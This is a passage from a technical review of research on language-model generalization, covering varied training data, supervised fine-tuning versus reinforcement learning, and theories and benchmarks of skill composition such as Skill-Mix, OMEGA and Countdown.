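Later work supports the main findings. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with 20 million people and models of a billion parameters. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) repeated the mixed training with three models of 20 to 210 million parameters. The models scored around 80% on questions absent from training. This figure includes credit for partly matching answers, so it isn't directly comparable with 86.6%. The models learned frequent biographies faster, but by the end their scores on rare and frequent ones were close. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through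 Generalization* (2025) added biographies to models that had already been through ordinary pretraining. Its own training method helped with a single version of each document, and helped more with several paraphrases.

### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

Varied data might matter less if a training method could produce general rules without it. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning (RL) does this better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each in a text version and an image version.

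In the first task, the model must combine four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows a route through city streets. It answered with compass directions in training and with "left" and "right" in the test. Two further tests changed only the pictures, from black cards to red and from New York to other cities. The researchers first gave the model some supervised fine-tuning, then continued training from that same point with each method, using equal amounts of computation.

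| What changed in the test | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Face-card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The scores for new direction words count single steps, not whole routes.

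Reinforcement learning did better in all six tests, and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse than it was at the start. But only the change in card colour is purely a change in presentation. Counting a king as 13 creates a new sum, and turning "north" into "left" requires knowing which way one is facing.

The gains on the card game with new values were also small, since the model still failed 85% of the hands. The gains depended heavily on a verifier, a program that checked each attempt and let the model try again. Accuracy on the new values rose by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one. Reinforcement learning didn't work without the initial supervised stage, because the untuned model's replies rambled and the scoring program couldn't reward them. When the supervised stage had gone on too long, the model kept applying the training rule even after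 reinforcement learning.

### The reply: prompts that never changed

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this failure to the data. If every training prompt contains the same instructions, the model can do well in training while ignoring them. The paper tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

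The Sokoban test changes the format without changing the puzzle. The moves were called "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but the test prompts gave them new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. After supervised fine-tuning on the correct moves alone, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the old names and Llama solved 92%, but neither solved any with the new names.

The researchers then kept the new names in the prompt but scored the replies by the old ones. Qwen now succeeded 93% of the time and Llama 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they answered with the names from training instead of following the instructions. With the same scoring in the card game, Llama succeeded 68% of the time but Qwen only 1%, so Qwen's errors there must have another cause.

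For the remedy, each Sokoban training example used four random words as names for the moves, and the card-game prompts gave the face cards various values. In a separate change, the researchers had the models learn from examples with a written chain of thought. These are Qwen's scores:

| Training | Sokoban, new names | Face cards all 5 or all 7 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
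|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, answers only | 0% | 23–25% | 6% | 0% |
| Varied prompts, answers only | 84–92% | 70–71% | 7% | 1% |
| Fixed prompts, chain of thought | 22–80% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
| Varied prompts, chain of thought | 97–100% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55–76% | 80–87% | 80% | 22% |

The explanation fits the Sokoban results very well, but it fits less well with the experiment it was meant to explain. Chu and colleagues tested face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, and on that test varied prompts alone raised Qwen's score from 6% to 7%. Chain of thought raised it much more, even when the prompts stayed fixed. One likely reason varied prompts helped so little is that the training hands contained no numbers above ten. The prompts could teach the model to look up what a king is worth, but they gave it no practice in calculating with 13.

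The source of the chains of thought also weakens the claim that supervised fine-tuning can do without reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, then took the chains of thought from its correct solutions. The experiment therefore shows that supervised examples can pass on what reinforcement learning has found, but not that people could have obtained equally good examples without it.

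Reinforcement learning is a weak baseline in this comparison because Llama learned Sokoban poorly with it, reaching only 43% with the familiar names. Lin, Sang and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint for each method by its average score on the tests, which somewhat inflates all of the figures. Every method still struggled with harder problems, and the best score on large Sokoban grids with two boxes was 40%.

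Chu and colleagues are still right that supervised fine-tuning on narrow data can destroy an ability the model already had. Lin, Sang and colleagues reproduced this. Their models followed new instructions well early in training, then quickly stopped doing so. Longer training can also help. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought first lowered performance outside the training domain, then raised it above the starting level. Stopping early would have made fine-tuning look like a failure in that experiment but a success in Sokoban.

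The debate has since shifted towards the training data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* concludes that whether supervised fine-tuning generalizes depends on the length of training, the data and the strength of the starting model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better in models that read images as well as text, but tries to close the gap by filtering the supervised examples. The logic problems in *SATQuest* show that reinforcement learning does not guarantee generalization either.

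### Models that tell training prompts from others

A model can also rely on a part of the prompt that shouldn't matter, rather than ignore a relevant part as the Sokoban models did. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, builds models with this fault on purpose. Its main experiment uses questions that differ only in which of two formatting tags they carry. Reinforcement learning on questions with either tag reduced accuracy with the other tag to zero.

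The proposed mechanism is that a model can contain a mixture of behaviours, and that training may change which one it shows without changing the behaviours themselves. In a simplified version, one behaviour answers correctly only after tag A, and the other only after tag B. If the model follows the first with probability w, then

accuracy after tag A = w

accuracy after tag B = 1 − w

Reinforcement learning on tag A rewards the first behaviour and pushes w towards 1, so accuracy after tag B falls to 0. The model still has the knowledge to solve the questions, but it is now more likely to follow a behaviour that doesn't use that knowledge after tag B.

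Varied training wouldn't automatically solve this. If half of the training questions carry each tag, average accuracy in the simplified version is

½w + ½(1 − w) = ½

whatever the value of w, so training has no reason to prefer either behaviour. It can do better only if the model also has, or discovers, a third behaviour that works after both tags. Even then, nothing in the training would penalise a behaviour that fails after a tag C.

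The researchers created the mixture themselves with supervised fine-tuning before applying reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this setup is deliberately simple and may not resemble failures that arise naturally. The experiment shows that training can improve a model in one format while making it useless in another, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

### General ability or wider coverage?

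The celebrity experiment is the best evidence that variety can teach something general. Its models were trained from scratch, and varied biographies of some people let them answer questions using facts about other people. The Sokoban result is weaker evidence. The models trained with random words could then use digits, letters and symbols, but they could already follow new instructions before fine-tuning, so the varied prompts may have preserved that ability more than they taught it.

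In both cases, the benefit was closely tied to what the training had varied. Varied biographies helped with other biographies, while general text didn't. Varied values for face cards helped with a new value if the model had practised that number, but hardly at all otherwise. As in DataAlchemy, a model can rely on any feature that stays fixed in its training data, and varying one feature prevents this only for that feature.

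Varied training can teach a model a rule that works on cases outside its training data, but the rule seems to apply mainly to the kind of variation in that data. For example, a model trained on sums written in digits, English words and Spanish words might well do better on sums in Italian words, but there is little reason to expect it to do better on sums with digits written down the columns of a grid.

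## Is a new format a new combination of skills?

Varied training helps mainly with the kind of variation it contains, possibly because reading a format is a skill like any other, and a model can fail when it has to combine that skill with one it has rarely used alongside it. This idea borrows from *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), which aims to explain why larger models can use more skills together and isn't about formats.

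### Texts as random sets of skills

Arora and Goyal use a graph that links each skill to the short texts a reader needs it for. One of their examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about councils and protests.

The theory makes four assumptions:

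- Each text needs k skills, drawn at random from the whole list.
- Multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", can test whether a model understands a text.
- A model's average error on these questions closely tracks its excess error in predicting the next word.
- Excess error falls with scale at a known rate.

Excess error is the part of the prediction error that a better model could remove. Some error always remains, because a writer could have continued in several ways. The theory takes the rate from a published scaling law for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

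error = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

No model can remove the 1.61, and the other two terms are the excess. If N and D both grow tenfold, the excess roughly halves, but the total may fall only slightly. This is why a small improvement in prediction can accompany a large improvement in understanding.

### From fewer errors to larger sets

The next step is to derive competence on particular skills from a low average error. This is difficult because the errors might all fall on texts that need the same skills.

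1. Let θ be the share of texts that the model misunderstands. If its average error on the questions is δ, and a text counts as misunderstood once its error reaches one half, θ is at most 2δ.
2. Because each text draws its skills at random, a small set of texts can't contain a large share of the uses of many different skills. Arora and Goyal prove that, whichever texts the model gets wrong, all but a share α of skills have at most βθ of their texts among the errors, provided that

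   H(θ) < kθ × [αβ log β + (1 − αβ) log((1 − αβ) / (1 − α))]

H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) measures how many ways there are to choose the misunderstood texts. The right-hand side measures how unlikely it is that their skills would overlap so much.
3. If each text needs eight skills and the model misunderstands 5% of texts, the formula guarantees a limit for at least 80% of skills: the model misunderstands no more than about 16.5% of the texts that use them.
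4. The argument extends to pairs of skills by joining texts two at a time. Each joined text uses 16 random skills, or eight random pairs, and counts as misunderstood if either half is misunderstood. At most 10% of joined texts are misunderstood, and the limit for pairs rises to about 31%.
5. If the model's error halves, it misunderstands 2.5% of single texts and at most 5% of joined ones, so the 16.5% limit that held for single skills now holds for pairs.

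If the assumptions hold, each tenfold increase in scale should therefore at least double the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence. Models should also reach a given level on common skills before rare ones.

The scaling law describes error on text held back from training, and most of that text presumably contains combinations of skills that the training text lacks. So the theory starts from the observation that models can handle new text of a familiar kind and derives how widely that success must be spread over skills, but it doesn't explain how a model combines them.

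### Why memorisation can't cover the combinations

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from 100. With 100 possible topics, that makes about 7.5 billion different writing tasks. Arora and Goyal give a larger example with 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Those skills form about 2.5 × 10²⁷ sets of eight, far more than the number of training tokens, so a model that is good at most of these sets can't have seen most of them in training.

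The smaller count isn't conclusive by itself, because a large training corpus has tens of billions of sentences. The argument also needs to consider how rare the skills are. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) estimated this for *Skill-Mix*, a test of whether models can combine skills in writing. After they removed the 17 most common of their 101 skills, an average skill occurred in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%. In a corpus of 50 billion sentences, the share of combinations of five skills and a topic that occur at all is then at most

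0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

About 7% of five-skill combinations appear in the training text, so if a model succeeds on more than 7% of the five-skill tasks, some of its successes must be new combinations. For six skills, the share is about 0.1%. Arora (2024) used this calculation in a lecture to argue that language models aren't "stochastic parrots", a critical term for models that only mimic their training text.

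### Skill-Mix

A Skill-Mix prompt names a topic and k skills and asks for a short text about the topic that uses all k skills. One prompt asks for at most two sentences about sewing that illustrate a metaphor, a red herring and *modus ponens* (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P). The limit is k − 1 sentences, so a model can't give each skill its own sentence. The prompt defines every skill with an example, and the model may revise its answer once.

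A text earns one point for each skill, plus one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the limit. GPT-4 graded each text three times, and the majority decided each point. Every model wrote three texts for each of 100 combinations, and only the best counted. In a harsher version, a skill earned no point if the text mentioned it by name, and only combinations without the 17 common skills counted. The shares of combinations with full marks were:

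| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, harsher version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, harsher version | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | | |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | | |

GPT-4's 12% on five skills is above the 7% limit, so Yu and colleagues conclude that more than a third of those successes were new combinations. But the margin is small, and the 12% may represent few successes. If they filtered the original 100 combinations instead of drawing new ones, about 39 remained, and 12% of those is about five. A later estimate by some of the same researchers put the limit at 11% for a corpus of two trillion tokens, and GPT-4 may have trained on more. Its 8% on six skills is about 80 times the limit for six skills,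 but probably rests on two or three successes. The calculation also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs.

Scores also depend on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B gave its own answers full marks on 90% of pairs, while GPT-4 gave them full marks on 28%. Human grading didn't easily settle this, because the marks of five language researchers who graded the same texts differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

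Larger models could generally combine more skills, as Arora and Goyal's theory predicts. But three sizes of LLaMA-2 are too few to test whether the number of skills doubles with each tenfold increase in scale, and Skill-Mix tests writing, while the theory is about understanding. These models all date from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the test is still in use. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) used it in *Skill Neologisms* to check whether a model can combine skills that it learned separately as new vocabulary items, and report that it can.

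### Learning to combine from examples

Skill-Mix doesn't test skills one at a time, so a low score could mean that a model can't combine skills or that it lacks the skills themselves. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) added a single-skill test in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* They fine-tuned two small models on 13,957 texts written by GPT-4 that had earned full marks: 4,077 with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three.

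The texts with two or three skills used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48, which included logic, common sense and reasoning about other minds, appeared in training only on their own. On combinations of those 48 skills, with topics that were also new, the shares with full marks were:

| Training | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, no fine-tuning | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
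| Single skills | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Singles and pairs | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, no fine-tuning | 85% | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Single skills | 97% | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Singles and pairs | 97% | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 97% | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-13B succeeded on 46% of single skills. If success on one skill were independent of success on another, it would succeed on about 21% of pairs. It succeeded on 28%, so its failures on single skills are enough to explain its failures on pairs. After training on single skills, the model had most of the skills but often couldn't use two together. The same calculation gives 76% for pairs, but it succeeded on only 43%. Training on pairs closed more than half of that gap.

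*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) distinguishes making new combinations of a familiar size from combining more skills than in training, which tables like this one group together. The evidence for new combinations is stronger here. Full training raised LLaMA-2-13B's score from 5% to 37% on triples of skills it had only practised singly, but it reached only 2% on sets of five. Mistral-7B did better on the larger sets, rising from 4% to 13% on sets of five. Arora and Goyal's theory covers only sets no larger than those in the training texts, so it doesn't apply to combining more skills than in training.

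The amount of training text can't explain the gains, because LLaMA-2-13B did better after training on 8,000 texts that included combinations of three skills than on more than 10,000 that used only one or two. When Claude 3 Opus graded combinations of three skills drawn from all 101, the model's score rose from 7% to 57%. This was a larger increase than when GPT-4 was the grader, so the improvement wasn't just GPT-4 favouring imitations of its own style.

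Zhao, Kaur and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. That conclusion may be too broad. The models practised on the same kind of prompt that the test used, so some of what they learned could be how to fit several devices into very few sentences. The researchers also describe the two groups of skills as closely related.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, the model didn't learn to chain the parts, which agrees with the earlier result from *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*.

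### Read, solve, express

None of this work treats a format as a skill. Applying it to formats is an inference, and it requires splitting a model's answer to a problem x into three steps:

answer = express(solve(read(x)))

To solve a sum written in Spanish, a model has to read "cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós" as 44 + 22, add the numbers, and write 66 as "sesenta y seis". Changing the notation changes the reading step and perhaps the writing step, but not the addition. With 20 notations, 50 kinds of calculation and 10 forms of answer, 80 skills make 10,000 combinations. A training corpus could easily cover all 80 skills and miss most of the combinations.

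*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2025) comes closest to testing this split. Models were asked either to turn a word problem into an expression, such as 12 × 50/60, or to calculate a given expression. Without written steps, they made more errors in calculating than in writing the expression. Chain of thought raised accuracy on calculation by 58.7 percentage points on average, but by only 6.7 on writing expressions with letters in place of numbers.

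The two steps also seem to occur in order inside the model. On simple word problems, Llama-3-8B represents the operation at layers 13 and 14, brings in the numbers at layers 15 and 16, and calculates from about layer 18. Cheng and colleagues copied activity from a problem whose solution was x − y into one that called for 5 + 3, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. The copied activity can't have contained the answer, as it might have in Naganna and colleagues' experiment, because a problem written in letters has no numerical answer.

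An experiment by Berthon and colleagues illustrates how the reading step can fail. Several open models had to apply a logical operation to three-bit sequences after seeing three examples. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt helped far more than describing the same operation in a sentence. Neither the name nor a description helped with the reverse operation, XNOR, whose name is about 15 times rarer in recent books. The models apparently found the procedure more easily from a familiar name than from an equivalent description.

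### What follows if the account is right

A model that usually succeeds at each step separately should still sometimes fail on the whole problem. Suppose it reads 95% of the Spanish number words correctly, solves 90% of the sums in digits and writes 98% of the answers correctly in Spanish. Even if these errors all fall on different problems, they spoil at most 17% of them, so a model that uses its skills as well together as apart should solve at least 83% of the Spanish sums. If it solves only 20%, most of the failures must come from combining the steps. The median model tested by de Varda and colleagues did about that badly, but we can't tell from its score alone whether it could read the numbers.

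Accuracy should also recover when the model first rewrites the problem in a familiar form, because that replaces one unfamiliar combination with two familiar tasks. The model has to do the rewriting itself, since the hard step may disappear if a person or another model does it. A fair test also needs a control in which the model writes just as much without changing the format, because extra text might help for other reasons. In a parallel case that doesn't involve formats, *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) finds that separately trained skills mostly fail together in one call to the model and succeed over two.

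Showing a model examples of each skill may not be enough for it to combine them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that adding examples of the simple tasks to a prompt can lower performance on the combined task, because models often fail to recognise which skill an example demonstrates.

Finally, practice on varied pairings should transfer to pairings the model hasn't seen. One could train a model on addition and subtraction in digits, English and Spanish, leaving out only Spanish subtraction, and then test it on that. The model would fail if it had learned each pairing as a separate task, but should succeed if it had learned to read Spanish numbers as a reusable skill, provided the training was varied enough to rule out shortcuts like the ones in DataAlchemy. This doesn't imply that the model would succeed in a notation it has never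 learned to read.

### Where the account is weak

Arora and Goyal deliberately leave "skill" undefined, which keeps their theorem general but makes it hard to apply. If adding in Spanish counts as one skill, a model that fails at it lacks that skill, but if it counts as two, the model has failed to combine them. Berthon and colleagues suggest testing this by measuring success on a skill with familiar partner skills and then with unfamiliar ones. If reading Spanish numbers works equally well with any calculation, it makes sense to call it a separate skill.

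The theory also gives no guarantee for unfamiliar or rare formats. Arora and Goyal state that their measure of competence doesn't cover a change in the kind of text, and an unfamiliar format is such a change. Their proof requires skills to mix at random, but in real text Italian number words probably occur with dates and prices much more often than with three-digit subtraction. The guarantee always exempts some skills. In the example above, up to a fifth could be much worse than the rest, and rare formats could easily be among them.

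Later theories relax the requirement that skills appear together. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) links two learned skills if they appear in the same text. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a model can combine skills if a chain of these links connects them, so Italian numbers and subtraction don't have to appear in the same text. But this is part of the theory's definition of combining skills, and real models may not work that way.

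Any failure on a problem presented in a new format can be described as a failure to compose reading with solving, but that description adds nothing unless someone has tested the steps separately. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, therefore requires the training set to cover each skill on its own. It also excludes problems that a model can solve by applying two skills one after the other, so reading a problem and then solving it wouldn't count as composition by its standard. When Cheng and colleagues tested the steps separately, arithmetic errors accounted for much of what had looked like poor reasoning.

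Skill composition explains failures after some format changes better than others. A cipher, a grid or a foreign number system clearly adds a reading step that the model may never have combined with the problem. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" hardly adds one, since both forms are common in text about money, yet Han and colleagues found many flips after such edits.

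## When do models combine skills they learned separately?

Ordinary pretrained models are poorly suited to testing whether separately learned skills combine, because nobody knows which skills they have already been trained to use together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* avoids this problem by teaching a model new skills one at a time and then testing it on tasks that need two at once.

### Skills that work alone and fail together

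Each skill is a soft prompt. A language model turns every token into a list of numbers before the first layer. A soft prompt is a block of such lists (20 in this experiment) that training adjusts directly while the model's parameters stay frozen. With the block placed before an input, the model performs one particular operation on that input, so the researchers can combine two skills by putting their blocks side by side.

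One set of skills changes strings of eight digits. For example, shifting left turns 26647378 into 66473782, and swapping neighbouring digits then turns that into 66747328. Another set edits the name or the total in a record. In training, the digit skills appeared next to operations the model already knew, but no two new skills appeared next to each other.

The researchers combined the skills in two ways. In the first, the model receives both blocks in one call and has to give the final result. In the second, the model applies one skill, a program reads its answer, and the model applies the other skill to that answer in a separate call.

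| Task | Model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

Weak skills can't explain this gap. The 88.2% includes a training run in which one skill never worked, and excluding that run raises it to 98.1%. But two calls also give the model more computation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit comes from having the intermediate answer written out.

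A model can sometimes combine two operations in one call. Models combined new digit skills with familiar operations from their training, and median accuracy was 100% in both orders. But the order can matter a lot. In a repeat of an experiment by Berthon and colleagues, who had reported that separately learned skills can combine, accuracy was about 13% in one order and between 44% and 90% in the other, a difference that averaging over both orders hides.

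### Why the combinations broke

Adding a second block moves the first block farther from the input. To test whether distance alone matters, the researchers left an empty gap of 20 positions between the first block and the input. All 66 skills they tested worked at least 80% of the time without the gap, but 63 of them worked less than 20% of the time with it. So changing the layout can disable a skill even when the instruction and the input stay the same. In a real combination something fills the gap, so this test doesn't measure how much of the original failure comes from distance.

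The researchers then retrained the digit skills with random vectors or neutral text inserted into half the inputs. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, all 18 retrained skills tolerated 20 random vectors, but their median accuracy in pairs was only 0.3%. On the two smaller Qwen models, a learned block did much more harm to its neighbour than a random block of the same length and magnitude. On the other two models, the random block often did similar harm, so interference between learned skills is only part of the explanation.

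Training skills next to other learned blocks helped the models combine them, but mostly with those exact blocks. After this training, median accuracy in combination reached 98.0% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 95.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers then replaced each of those other blocks with a new one that they had trained separately for the same operation. Every new block worked at least 90% of the time alone, but accuracy in combination fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, respectively. This is a little like a model following an instruction in the wording it practised but failing when the same instruction is reworded.

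Repairs had the same limitation. The researchers retrained one block of a failed pair on examples of the combination. With eight examples, this often ruined the block's original skill unless they also rehearsed that skill on its own. With rehearsal and 256 examples for each training pair, accuracy for one set of skills on Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 90.4% on the repaired combinations. On combinations whose first skill was left out of the repair, accuracy was 10.4%, compared with 5.7% before any repair.

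The repaired block probably learned to work with the particular activity that its partners produced. The training didn't require skills to produce results in a common form that any other skill could use. Tests of the models' internal activity didn't identify a shared mechanism, so this explanation remains a guess.

Soft prompts are also an unusual way to specify a skill, so the researchers wrote ordinary instructions for the record edits, with a procedure and two worked examples for each. With these instructions, the 7B model did about as well making both edits in one call as in two for 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different fields, while the soft prompts failed on all 18. The model still did worse in one call on all six pairs where the order of the edits changed the result. The written instructions contain more information than the soft prompts, so being in words may not be why they worked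 better.

### Rewriting before solving

The two-call test resembles asking a model to rewrite a Spanish sum in digits and then solve it.

However, the researchers told the model which skills to apply and in what order. In ordinary use, a model would have to detect without help that a problem needs rewriting. The experiment shows how much a written intermediate result can help, but it did not test a change of format, because the skills were changes to digits and records.

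The Robust Reasoning Benchmark required models to rewrite real problems, but Golikov and colleagues scored only the final answers, so the results don't show how often the models rewrote the problems correctly.

### Practising single skills or combinations

Models can also learn to combine skills through further training. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 string operations that had meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved examples with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, so that it had to learn which operation each name referred to.

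The model then trained on nested problems such as func_2(func_16(x)). Training used one group of operations and testing used the other, so the model had to combine operations it had learned individually but had not practised together. Reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final string. The supervised comparison, rejection fine-tuning, used the same pairs but trained the model to reproduce its own correct solutions.

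| Further training | Two operations | Three operations | Four operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single operations | Below 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27–30% | About 15% |

The top row is good evidence of a failure to combine skills. That model got about 90% of single operations right, so it should have got about 81% of pairs right if errors were independent. Reinforcement learning on pairs closed much of the gap and helped with deeper nesting than the model was trained on. Accuracy still roughly halved with each extra operation. Yuan and colleagues classify 55% of the remaining errors as mistakes in a single operation, so the model may be less reliable on the strings that earlier operations produce.

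Yuan and colleagues also found some transfer to a different task, Countdown, in which the solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After practice on string combinations, a model that already had the basic Countdown skills reached 35% on problems of the third difficulty level, without any practice on combined Countdown problems. This suggests that the model had learned something about working through a problem in steps, which could also help with new formats, though they didn't test that.

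Their conclusion that reinforcement learning is a key ingredient has some support. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used a small artificial grammar with fully known pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on and then stalled. But in both comparisons, supervised training used only solutions that the model could already find. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues improved skill combination with supervised examples from GPT-4, so good demonstrations seem able to teach this too.

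### Why OMEGA found so little composition

*OMEGA* found much less benefit from reinforcement learning. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 mathematics problems for each setting and tested three kinds of generalization:

| Kind | What changes in the test | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | The problems are harder but of the same kind | Logic puzzles reached 83%, geometry gained 8 points |
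| Compositional | The problems need two skills that the model practised separately | Gains were usually below 6 points |
| Transformative | The familiar method no longer works well | Mostly little or no gain |

The exploratory gains did not extend to the hardest problems about greatest common divisors, where accuracy stayed at 3% even when the training included problems one level easier. In one transformative test on matrix rank, training lowered accuracy from 70% to 40%, apparently by strengthening a method that didn't suit the new problems.

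Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak compositional result to the training data, which contained single skills but no combinations. Their own model also failed after practice on single operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on separate skills didn't reliably improve combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improved the separate skills too.

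*OMEGA*'s poor results are also weaker evidence about new formats than they may seem, because it excludes problems that a model can solve one skill at a time, such as Yuan and colleagues' string problems or a sum written in Spanish.

Some of *OMEGA*'s pairings also make it hard to tell whether the model had the necessary skills. In one test, the model has to find how many rectangles fit inside a regular 12-sided polygon. It was trained on problems about rotating a polygon's diagonals and problems about counting patterns in random strings of letters. After training, accuracy was 69% on the rotation problems but 16% on the pattern problems, so weakness at counting patterns could by itself explain most failures on the combined problems.

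In another pairing, the training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so the model can't discover it by finding the real roots of both polynomials. It needs a way of factoring that a question about real roots may never have required.

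### When practice is too difficult

Training on combinations doesn't always work either. *Select and Improve* reports that it failed when the model had no earlier examples of two-part chains, and notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

The conflict may come from how often the model succeeded at the start. The reinforcement learning method that Yuan and colleagues used makes several attempts at each problem and compares their scores. If every attempt fails, the final answer gives the method nothing to reinforce. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. The share of problems with at least one success is

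1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 15% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts will produce at least one correct answer to learn from on about 73% of problems. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to 0.8% of problems. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could probably already solve sometimes, whereas *Select and Improve* used chains of three to five parts.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) provides further evidence for this explanation. On chains of four string operations, direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice as many training tokens. Supervised training on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With only operations that preserve the length of the string, accuracy was 48% after supervised training and 61% after reinforcement learning. Supervised training therefore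 produced most of the improvement here, which also counts against the idea that only reinforcement learning can teach composition.

A model may also need practice using skills separately. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic chains of 8, 16 or 24 operations, in which each written step carried out two operations. The models could then solve longer chains with an even number of operations, but failed when the number was odd, because they had learned a pair of operations as a single step and couldn't split it to carry out the one left over.

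Reinforcement learning on chains of 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations largely fixed this, even though it rewarded only the final answer. The models then solved many odd-length chains they had previously answered at close to chance. A model that has seen a notation in only one kind of problem might similarly struggle to separate reading the notation from solving that kind of problem. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment kept the notation fixed.

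### New structure and greater length

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* uses Countdown to test separately how models handle longer problems and problems with a new structure. In Countdown, a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A problem is longer if it uses more numbers, and has a new structure if it arranges the same number of operations in a new way.

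The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers. They sampled the possible structures almost evenly, because ordinary random generation produces far too many simple additions. For the 1.5B model, the share of correct attempts was:

| Training | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 83% | 36% |
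| Supervised, answers only | 65% | 38% | 9% |
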